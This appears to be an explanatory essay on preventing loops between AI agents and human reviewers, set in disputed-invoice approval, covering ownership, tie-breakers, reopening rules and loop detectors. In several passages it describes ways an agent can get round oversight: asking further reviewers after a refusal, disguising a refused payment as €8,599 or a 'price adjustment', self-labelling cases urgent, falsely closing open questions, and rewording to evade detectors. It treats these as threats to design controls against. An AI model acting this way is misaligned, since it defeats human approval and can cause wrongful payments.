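A case that had a named owner at the start can still get lost when it is handed to someone else. Suppose the finance reviewer forwards the price question to purchasing and closes it. If the message goes to a buyer who has left the company, neither department is working on the case. Under the second rule, finance remains responsible until a named person in purchasing accepts the case.

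*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Forwarding a message transfers none of these. In medicine, unclear responsibility can cause serious harm. CRICO, the risk management organisation of Harvard's medical institutions, identified 46 malpractice claims from 2006 to 2015 that involved referrals and cost $11 million. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a common contributing factor was failure to identify who was coordinating the patient's care.

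The sender should also specify what the receiver is taking on. A checklist from the American College of Physicians, reprinted in the institute's report, lets the referring doctor choose between asking for advice, sharing the patient's care and handing it over entirely. Finance could ask purchasing to decide whether a price was agreed, while finance stays responsible for the payment. An automatic receipt from a ticket system doesn't count as acceptance. If purchasing accepts, its reply should restate what it will decide and give a date, for example "I'll decide by Wednesday whether we agreed to €215."

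Finance should stay responsible for the question until purchasing accepts it, because otherwise purchasing could ignore the message and nobody would follow up. This may seem unfair to finance, since only purchasing can answer the question and it could still avoid the work by never accepting. Finance therefore needs another way to hand over the case. The institute's report gives the example of a policy under which a specialist's office that can't reach a patient after three attempts must tell the referring doctor. Similarly, if purchasing hasn't accepted within a day, finance could pass the case to someone with the power to assign it.

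### A named person to break ties

Finance and purchasing may both answer promptly and still disagree. For example, finance may want to pay the €8,000 on the order, while purchasing wants to pay €8,600 to keep the supplier happy. If neither can overrule the other, asking them again will only produce the same two answers. The company should name one person to decide such cases, perhaps the finance director's deputy, and another to decide them when that person is away.

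That person must be able to end the dispute. In *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, a human arbiter's answer by contrast counts as just one more vote alongside the other verifiers' votes. If no escalation resolves the dispute, the case closes as "unverifiable", without a settlement. This is more honest than pretending the two sides agreed, but it would leave the invoice unpaid.

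The tie-breaker will often know less about the case than either department, and could make a worse decision. Whether to allow more time depends on how much it would improve the decision and what the delay would cost. If a wrong decision costs €600, and four more days of enquiries would raise the tie-breaker's chance of being right from 70% to 90%, waiting saves 0.2 × €600 = €120 on average. If each day of delay costs €50 in staff time and interest, waiting costs €200, so it is better to decide now. At €20 a day, waiting costs €80 and is worthwhile.

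The tie-breaker should record the reason for the decision in a sentence or two. If the same two departments keep disagreeing about the same kind of price change, the company can turn these decisions into a general rule and stop sending such cases to the tie-breaker.

### Cases that may not go back

For a few cases, even one more return does too much harm. The Danish liaison officers' "red button" was meant for patients in this position. A company could apply the same idea to an invoice that two departments have already returned, or one where a late payment would stop an important delivery. The department that receives such a case may ask questions, approve or refuse the payment, or transfer the case to anyone who accepts it, but it can't return it unsettled.

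Every sender may claim that its case is special. Suppose 5% of the month's 800 disputed invoices can't be sent back and each takes a manager 15 minutes, for a total of 40 cases and 10 hours of work. If senders label a quarter of the invoices this way, the manager has 200 cases and 50 hours of work, and will probably start approving them without reading them. The company should therefore set narrow criteria for the label, let the software apply them, and check the number of labeled invoices each month. The agent shouldn't be able to apply the label itself, since it may do so whenever that gets a faster answer.

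The rule could also force someone to decide a question they don't understand, which is a good reason to apply it to departments instead of individuals. A junior reviewer in purchasing can pass the invoice to a colleague, as long as purchasing keeps it until somebody there decides.

### Reopening only on new evidence

After a refusal, the agent should raise the same request again only if it has evidence that the reviewer didn't have and that could change the decision. An email in which the buyer agreed to €215 would qualify. Writing the request better or getting a second AI system to agree with it would not.

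To apply this rule, the software needs a record of what the reviewer relied on. Bhadane and colleagues propose such a record and use it mainly to catch approvals that have gone out of date. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before payment, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The amount was one of the recorded facts behind the approval, so the approval no longer permits payment and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. A change to an unrelated fact would not have affected the approval. If the estimate later returned to $4,800, the claim would still need a new decision.

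Suppose the owner approves €8,600 for 40 units and the warehouse then corrects its count to 38. At €215 each, the company owes only €8,170, so the agent has to reopen the settled case and ask again before it pays. If facts change often, this can produce a new loop in which each approval goes out of date before the agent can use it. Approval with limits avoids much of this problem. If the owner had approved €215 for each confirmed unit, up to €8,600, the agent wouldn't have needed to ask again.

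Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases and found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. Their system stopped 14 of the approved actions in time. The other had already taken effect and had to be compensated for. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so it was bound to miss all 15. The replay shows that the method works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real approvals go out of date.

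A reopened case also needs a link to the original. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, a completed, cancelled, rejected or failed task can't restart. *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's documentation, explains that a follow-up request starts a new interaction that can refer to the old task. This protects the first decision from later changes, but the new task may look like a first request. The software should follow the reference and show the reviewer the earlier refusal, the reason for it and the evidence that has changed.

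A reviewer can also wrongly refuse a request on the evidence they already had. Suppose the refusal gives "only 38 units arrived" as the reason, but the warehouse record attached to the request shows 40. The agent has no new evidence, so a strict rule would leave the mistake in place. The company could allow one objection per refusal if it points to a specific contradiction between the reason and the record. The objection should go to the tie-breaker with the refusal, and the agent must accept the result. RAILS has a broader right of appeal. Either party can challenge a provisional settlement within a fixed period, and the case then returns for a new decision. Such a time limit is useful when money is about to be transferred, but it shouldn't bind a company that discovers fraud a month later.

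### Asking another reviewer after a refusal

An agent that isn't allowed to ask the same reviewer again might ask a different one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If its task is to get invoices paid and its software lists five reviewers, trying the next name is an obvious step.

Suppose each reviewer approves 10% of the requests they should refuse. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently and an agent asks one after another until someone approves, a bad request succeeds 27% of the time with three reviewers (1 − 0.9³), 41% with five, and 65% with ten. Reviewers in the same department probably miss the same things, which lowers these figures. An agent that improves its wording after each refusal would raise them.

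A refusal should therefore apply to the request, whoever receives it next. The software can compare the supplier, the order and the purpose of the payment instead of relying on an exact match, which an agent could avoid by asking for €8,599 or by presenting the €600 as a separate "price adjustment". The same check should cover requests from other agents. Anyone who gets the request a second time should see the first refusal before answering.

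An agent sometimes has good reason to ask a second person, for instance if the first had no authority to decide. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, a junior underwriter approves insurance for a property worth $8.2 million, although the company's rules require a senior underwriter's approval. The system rejects the approval and sends the case to a senior underwriter. The invoice agent should likewise be free to take a case openly to someone with more authority. After a refusal, it shouldn't ask another reviewer at the same level, and the payment system should reject an approval obtained that way.

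The junior underwriter had also relied on the agent's summary, which described three separate departures from the insurer's guidelines as "one material issue". A second reviewer could make the same mistake if the agent summarises the first refusal, so the software should show that refusal in the first reviewer's own words.

### Why people must be able to reopen a case

Rules that stop an agent from asking again can also stop a person from correcting a mistake. Suppose the owner approves €8,600 on Thursday afternoon. An hour later, the buyer says nobody agreed to the new price. If the software lets no one change the approval, the agent will pay on Friday even though two people know the payment is wrong.

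Closing a case should prevent the agent from reopening it, but people should remain free to reopen it or stop the work. Unlike an agent, a person who reopens a case has to spend time on it and answer for the decision, which discourages pointless repetition. People may also know things that aren't in the records, such as that a caller from the supplier didn't sound like the usual contact. If delaying a payment by a day costs €50 and a fraudulent payment would lose €8,600, stopping the payment is worthwhile even if the chance of fraud is only 0.6%.

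An instruction to stop must take precedence over any earlier approval, and the agent shouldn't argue that the matter is settled. The payment system needs to check for such an instruction immediately before it sends the money, because an earlier check would miss any instruction that arrived afterward.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Wang, He and colleagues propose that when a person withdraws an agent's authority, the agent may not use it again, but the purchases and promises it has already made remain binding. If the agent has paid the €8,600, someone has to recover the €600 or accept the loss.

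This freedom lets people create loops too. Finance could reopen the case to pay €8,000, and purchasing could reopen it the next day to pay €8,600. The company can prevent most of this by having different rules for stopping a payment and replacing a decision. Anyone who works on the invoice should be able to stop the payment immediately, without having to prove anything, but only the owner or someone more senior should be able to replace the decision, and their name and reason should be recorded.

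A stop also needs an end, or the invoice will sit unpaid with nobody working on it. Wang, He and colleagues propose that every hold include a condition for resuming work, a deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes. For the invoice, the buyer could write "Stop until the supplier confirms the price in writing. If they haven't confirmed by noon on Tuesday, the accounts payable manager decides."

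## Detecting a loop while it is running

Closure rules work only if somebody notices in time that a case has stopped making progress. This is hard for the people involved because each sees one request at a time. An agent that has lost its earlier context can't notice it either. A detector is a program that reads a case's record after every round and raises an alarm when the case seems stuck.

### What to record

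A detector can only find what the log contains. For the disputed invoice, the software should record eight things in every round.

| Field | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Finance | Returns to an earlier holder |
| Time | Monday, 10:40 | Long waits and rapid exchanges |
| Request | "Should we pay €8,600?" | Repeated requests |
| Answer | "Please ask purchasing." | Repeated answers |
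| Decision | None yet | Reversals |
| Open questions | Did purchasing agree to €215? Did all 40 units arrive? | Progress, or the lack of it |
| New evidence | None | Rounds that add nothing |
| Earlier case | Last month's case about the same invoice | Loops that continue under a new number |

The software should fill in most of these fields, as with the "already tried" part of a request. The open questions and the new evidence take some judgement, so the agent can propose an entry for each and the reviewer can correct it when answering.

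The log should name the person holding a case as well as their team. Otherwise it won't show when two people in the finance department keep passing a case to each other.

### Returns and exact repeats

The simplest detector keeps a list of everyone who has held the case and counts each time the case returns to someone on the list. This finds both the pattern A, B, A and longer loops, such as one through purchasing and the warehouse. But between an agent and a single reviewer, every answer returns the case to the agent, so the detector only counts rounds. Tracking only the people is more useful.

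Even then, the count can't distinguish a useful return, like many of the early ones in the Vista fault reports, from a useless one.

A second detector looks for exact repeats by turning each step into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certain to differ if one character changes. Roitman recommends hashing each action together with its result and raising an alarm if the same hash appeared in the last few steps. Including the result matters because an agent that asks the warehouse the same question and gets a new answer isn't stuck.

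*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Comparing each tool call and its exact inputs with earlier calls caught such loops within three repetitions, whereas the existing limits on the number of steps took far too long to react.

Exact repeats are also fairly good evidence of a problem. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose IT faults. They found no case where fetching the same data twice helped, although an agent could have a good reason to do it, such as rechecking the data in light of new evidence. Most of the repeated calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting.

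The method fails when a question is reworded. "Should we pay €8,600?" and "Is €8,600 the right amount?" have different hashes, and language models vary their wording without being told to. *The cognitive companion* (2026) criticises several widely used programs for building agents because they don't compare what the steps mean. LangGraph counts steps and stops at 25 by default, and OpenHands looks for five fixed patterns.

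A partial remedy is to hash the log's other fields instead of the text, leaving out the time because it always changes. If the holder, decision, open questions and evidence all match those from two rounds ago, the case is back where it was, however the agent phrased its request. The agent could still defeat this check by rewording the open questions, so the software should give each question a number.

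### Similar requests

A third detector measures how similar successive requests are. One simple measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose the agent sends these three requests:

1. "May I pay €8,600 for invoice 417 today?"
2. "May I pay €8,000 for invoice 417 today?"
3. "Is the higher amount on that bill acceptable?"

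Requests 1 and 2 share seven of their nine words, a similarity of 78%, although they call for different decisions. Requests 1 and 3 call for the same decision and share no words. With an alarm threshold of 75%, the detector would wrongly flag request 2 as a repeat of request 1 and miss that request 3 is one.

Roitman suggests comparing meanings instead. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector raises an alarm if two successive actions have a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. This should recognise requests 1 and 3 as related, though perhaps not at so high a threshold. But it may also treat requests 1 and 2 as nearly identical, since only one figure differs. In a finance department, the dispute is about that figure, so the software should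 compare amounts, dates and account numbers separately.

### Reversed decisions

Some cases go back and forth between conflicting decisions, for example when finance keeps ordering a payment of €8,000 and purchasing keeps changing it to €8,600. A detector for this pattern records each decision and counts how often a new one overturns the last.

Jha and colleagues use a counter to stop loops in a program that looks for the cause of a computer failure. An AI model examines one component at a time and labels it as healthy, as the origin of the fault, or as a symptom of a fault elsewhere. When a label changes, the program examines the neighbouring components again, which can change their labels too. If a component's label changes more times than a set limit, the program labels it "Defer", meaning the evidence is inconclusive, and doesn't change the label again. Since each label can change only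 a limited number of times, the investigation must end.

The limit on reversals can't be zero, because some reversals are right. In one of their examples, a database runs out of memory and looks like the cause of the failure. Traffic data then shows that another service was sending too many requests, and the program eventually traces them to a flash sale. Without the reversals, an engineer would have restarted the database, and it would have failed again. In their tests, letting new evidence spread this way increased the share of root causes that the program found consistently by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

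A reversal counter for invoices should therefore distinguish reversals that cite new evidence from those that don't. Two reversals without new evidence are a strong sign that finance and purchasing disagree and that someone else has to decide. Sending the case to the tie-breaker would be the equivalent of "Defer." The counter can't detect a loop, though, if nobody has made a decision to reverse.

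### Counting open questions

The strongest detector measures progress directly. The log lists the questions that someone must answer before the case can close, and the detector checks whether the number of unanswered questions falls.

If every round lowers the number by at least one, the exchange has to end. Let *n* be the number of open questions at the start and *q*ₖ the number after *k* rounds. Then

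*q*ₖ ≤ *n* − *k*.

The number of open questions can't be negative, so *n* − *k* can't be either, and *k* can be at most *n*. An invoice with four open questions needs at most four rounds. Programmers use the same argument to prove that a loop in a program will finish. The argument depends on the count being a whole number, since a quantity that can fall by fractions can keep falling forever without reaching zero.

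The guarantee fails if people are allowed to add questions. If each round answers one question and raises another, the number of open questions stays at four forever, even though every round seems productive. But banning new questions would be as dangerous as banning late objections.

One solution is to cap the number of questions people can add. If they can add at most *m* in total and each round answers at least one question, there can be at most *n* + *m* rounds. Another is to limit how many times a question can be split into smaller ones. For example, if a round can split a question into two, and each half into two more, but no further, one question takes at most seven rounds: one to split it, two to split the halves and four to answer the parts. Under either limit, the company can exempt signs of fraud and accept that those cases have no guaranteed end.

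An agent can also lower the count of open questions by declaring one answered, so the software should close a question only when the log records a document or person that settles it. The count also treats all questions as equal. A case that quickly goes from five questions to one may be stuck on the only one that matters, so the detector should track the number of rounds since the last answer, not the number of questions remaining.

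### Two invoices with the same pattern

Suppose two invoices each go to finance, then to purchasing, then back to finance and back to purchasing. Both start with four open questions: whether the agent read the figures correctly, whether purchasing agreed to €215 a unit, whether all 40 units arrived, and whether purchasing will correct the order.

| Holder | First invoice | Open questions | Second invoice | Open questions |
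|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Confirms the figures and decides to pay €8,000 unless purchasing agreed to more | 3 | "Purchasing needs to look at this price." | 4 |
| Purchasing | Finds an email that agrees to €215 if all 40 units arrive together | 2 | "Invoice queries go to finance." | 4 |
| Finance | Confirms the delivery and changes the decision to €8,600 | 1 | "We can't settle prices here. Please ask the buyers." | 4 |
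| Purchasing | Corrects the order | 0 | "This is an accounts matter." | 4 |

The agent words its request differently each time. The detectors give these results:

| Detector | First invoice (productive) | Second invoice (stuck) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to an earlier holder | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly repeated text | None | None |
| Similar meaning | Probably low | Probably high |
| Reversed decisions | 1 | 0 |
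| Fall in open questions | From 4 to 0 | None |

Only the number of open questions clearly distinguishes the two invoices, and after two rounds it already shows no progress on the second. Counting returns doesn't distinguish them. Counting reversals makes the first invoice look like the loop instead of the second, because finance rightly changed its mind about the first and nobody decided anything about the second.

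The weaker detectors are still worth having because they work on logs kept for other purposes, whereas few companies record open questions. They can also flag cases that a person should read.

### Ping-pong in Volvo's support tickets

Volvo's IT department in Belgium gave researchers such a log in 2013 for an annual competition in analysing business records, which twelve teams entered. The department asked how often cases "ping pong" between support teams and which teams were most involved. *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013* (van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, 2013) reports that the log covered 7,554 incidents with 65,533 recorded events, or about nine events each, along with a smaller number of longer-term problems.

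The log had no field for ping-pong, so each group of analysts had to decide what to count. Arias and Rojas (2013), in *BPIC 2013*, looked for cases whose status went from in progress to waiting in a queue and back to in progress. That sequence would also match a case that a team put back in its own queue and picked up later, so they also examined which teams passed work to each other. They found 13 teams with such cycles, and six of those teams accounted for most of the cycles.

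Their analysis included only cases that took more than 33 days, about 6% of the total, so it can't show how common ping-pong was. They noticed the same pattern in some quick cases but left those out. Without quick cases for comparison, their results also can't show whether ping-pong slows cases down.

Other teams reached different conclusions. In *Analysis of the Volvo IT Incident and Problem Handling Processes*, Paszkiewicz and Picard (2013) reported little ping-pong, concentrated in particular places. Dudok and van den Brand found it prominent in some teams and products, and found that cases with more handovers took longer to resolve. The judges' summary gives no overall rate. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2013) won first prize for *Process Mining-based Understanding and Analysis of Volvo IT's Incident and Problem Management*, and one judge praised them for defining their interpretations clearly.

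Van Geffen and Niks initially assumed in *Accelerate DMAIC using Process Mining* that ping-pong makes cases take longer. When they compared products, they found only limited evidence of this for the two they examined more closely. Two products aren't enough to settle the question, and hard cases could again explain both the handovers and the delay. One judge made a similar point about slow teams, which may receive the more complicated cases. A company that wants to detect loops should therefore write down its definition of a loop before it counts anything, and include the quick cases.

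### How often agents repeat themselves

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on repetition in agents. It sorts failures from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Repeating a finished step was the most common kind, at 15.7%, and failing to recognise when to stop accounted for another 12.4%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all failures, not of all runs. The models were also much older than those of late 2026.

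These figures don't apply directly to an agent and a reviewer, because the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied share a workspace and a program that coordinates the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition in this sense doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context, which is closer to the situation of an agent and a reviewer. They can still loop, but the repetition is in the exchange between them, so a log of the agent's steps alone may not show it.

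*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defined a loop strictly, as the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its test runs and another in 28.9%. The paper also measured stagnant reasoning, where successive passages of the agent's reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 75%, and found it in only 3.6% of the first model's runs. An agent can evidently repeat an action while wording its reasoning differently, so a detector should examine the agent's actions.

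Repetition is a weak sign of failure when it is defined more loosely. When Jha and colleagues applied Cemri's categories to their own agents, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but also in 59% of successful ones. Wrongly confirming a faulty result was a much stronger sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For the invoice, this suggests checking whether the last answer settled the question before considering how often the agent has asked.

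Failing to recognise when to stop is easier to detect if the company uses named terminal states. The software can then block any request that repeats a refused one without new evidence, and it doesn't need a threshold to do so.

Some loops can be found in a program's code before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a tool that looks for repeated paths with no effective limit. In one program, whenever the model outputs a web search request, the software adds the search result to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of repeats. A command that seems to end the repetition ends only a smaller loop inside it. The tool reported 74 such faults in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

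That is less than 1% of the projects, but the number of faults the tool missed is unknown. The tool is also designed to ignore loops that can be recognized only from what the messages mean. A reviewer who keeps writing "please check the amount" creates that kind of loop, so checking the code beforehand can't replace watching the case.

### Where to set the threshold

Organisations and software developers have chosen quite different numbers.

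| Source | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | Identical calls | Within 3 repetitions |
| University of Minnesota's *TDX Incident* | Moves of a support ticket between teams | 4 or more |
| Jha and colleagues | Examinations of the same component | At most 5 |
| The study of Vista fault reports | Reassignments | More than 5 |
| LangGraph | Steps of any kind | 25 by default |

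A low threshold makes sense for events that are rarely useful, such as identical calls, but a count that includes useful steps needs a higher one. The threshold should also depend on how much harm a delay would do. The university's help page calls a ticket "bouncing" once it has moved four or more times, which is reasonable if a move takes an hour. That rule would have missed the two invoices above, which had each moved only three times. If every move takes a working day and the case starts on Monday, the fourth move falls on Friday, when the payment is due.

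A company can choose its own threshold by running the detector silently for a month. Someone then reads the cases it would have flagged, along with a sample of the others, and decides which were stuck. Without the sample of unflagged cases, the company would learn how many alarms were false but not how many loops the detector missed.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are stuck. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

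| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not stuck | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 cases are stuck in a loop, a detector that flags 80% of the stuck cases and 10% of the healthy ones raises 135 alarms. Only 40 of them, or 30%, are right, because there are so many more healthy cases than stuck ones. If someone spends 10 minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 1,350 minutes, so each loop found has to save an average of at least 34 minutes to make the work worthwhile. A weaker signal would be useless, since replacing the 80% and 10% with the rates for repeated steps in Gemini 3 Flash, 71% and 59%, would produce about 36 true alarms and 560 false ones.

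The 10% false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole case. If the detector has a 10% chance of a false alarm in each round, independently of earlier rounds, a healthy case that lasts five rounds has a 41% chance of triggering at least one.

The best remedy is to run the detector only on cases that could plausibly be stuck. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 cases reach a third round, including all 50 stuck ones. If the detector runs only on those 300, it still finds 40 loops but wrongly flags only 25 of the 250 healthy cases, so 62% of its alarms are correct. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because healthy cases that last three rounds look more like loops than those that end after one.

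Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If their mistakes were independent, two detectors with these rates would together give 32 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The actual reduction will be smaller, because a productive case that returns to finance twice is also likely to contain similar requests, so both detectors will often make the same mistake.

To find signs of loops that every detector misses, a company can divide the total review time for the queue by the number of invoices it settles. Macedo proposes a similar measure for coding agents, based on the cost of each change that passes its checks. A steady rise in review time per settled invoice would suggest that some cases are looping undetected, though it could also mean that the invoices have become harder.

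### Separate thresholds for on and off

A detector with a single threshold can itself cause a loop. Suppose an alarm turns on when the similarity between successive requests rises above 0.90 and turns off when it falls below that. If the scores are 0.88, 0.91, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.87, the alarm turns on and off twice. If the case goes to a manager each time the alarm turns on and comes back each time it turns off, it moves four times, which is enough to count as bouncing at the University of Minnesota.

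Mobile phone networks have the same problem. A phone halfway between two masts receives both signals at about the same strength, and a passing lorry can briefly make either one stronger. If the network always used the stronger mast, it would keep switching the phone back and forth, which engineers also call ping-pong. So the network switches only when the other mast is stronger by a clear margin, such as 3 decibels (about twice the power), and switches back only when the first mast is stronger by the same margin.

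This use of two thresholds is called hysteresis. Networks usually also require the difference to last for a short time. If the margin is too large, the phone will stay connected to a mast with a very weak signal, and the call may drop.

For the invoice, the alarm could turn on after two rounds without an answer to any open question, and turn off only after someone has answered two questions or made a decision. One trivial answer would then not send the case back to the reviewer who was stuck on it. However, a manager would sometimes keep a case that the reviewer could have finished.

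Jha and colleagues use a related method, a cooldown, which requires their program to examine at least two other components before it returns to one it has just examined. This stops the program from switching rapidly back and forth between two neighbouring components, but on its own it only slows a loop. A cooldown makes more sense when something useful can happen in the meantime, such as the buyer returning from holiday.

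### What an alarm should do

Since most alarms may be false, the first response should take little effort and do no harm. The software can hold the next request and ask the agent what has changed since the last one. If the agent can point to new evidence, the request goes ahead. Roitman also suggests telling the agent to try a fundamentally different approach and restarting it with only the goal and the main findings. Neither step needs a reviewer. The monitor tested with ImpasseBench similarly reminded the agent of its options. A restart must not reset the count of rounds.

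If the next round still leaves every open question unanswered, the case should go to a named person outside the loop who has the authority to decide it, such as the tie-breaker. That person needs the log more than another summary of the invoice. The log should show who has held the case, which question nobody has answered, and what each holder said about it. The person can then choose any of the outcomes available at a round limit.

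Sending the alarm to the ordinary queue would be much worse. The finance reviewer who settles half of all requests in each round has 20 minutes to spare a day. At 40 cases a day, 1,000 cases take 25 working days, which gives the reviewer 500 spare minutes. The 135 alarms, at 5 minutes each, take 675 minutes, so the queue grows. Answers then become shorter and vaguer, more cases look stuck, and the detector raises more alarms. If each alarm opens a new ticket, the original loop also continues under a new ticket number.

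Even when an alarm goes to the right person, answering it can become routine. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* stops when it detects a loop and asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". If the user chooses "Allow", the agent can carry out the action once before the detector becomes active again. This design is sensible for a single false alarm, but if the user always chooses "Allow", the loop continues. An alarm about a case should therefore reach a person only once, and that person should respond by deciding the case or naming a new owner, not by giving permission to continue.

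There is little direct evidence that handing a case to a person after such an alarm improves results. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, tested a second program that monitors an agent and hands the task to a person, with a summary of what the agent tried, when the agent repeats itself, takes too long or meets an overly complex task. The success rate rose from 75.8% in 512 runs without the monitor to 83.6% in 517 runs with it.

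The handovers can't explain that improvement. The monitored agent succeeded in 432 runs, about 40 more than it would have at the old success rate, but it handed over only three times, and only one of those runs succeeded. The average run lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for a language model to answer, so the runs were presumably simulations. Xu acknowledges that the test covered only one predefined kind of failure. A better test would randomly send some real stuck cases to a new person and leave others with the same reviewer, then compare how many the company settled and how long that took.
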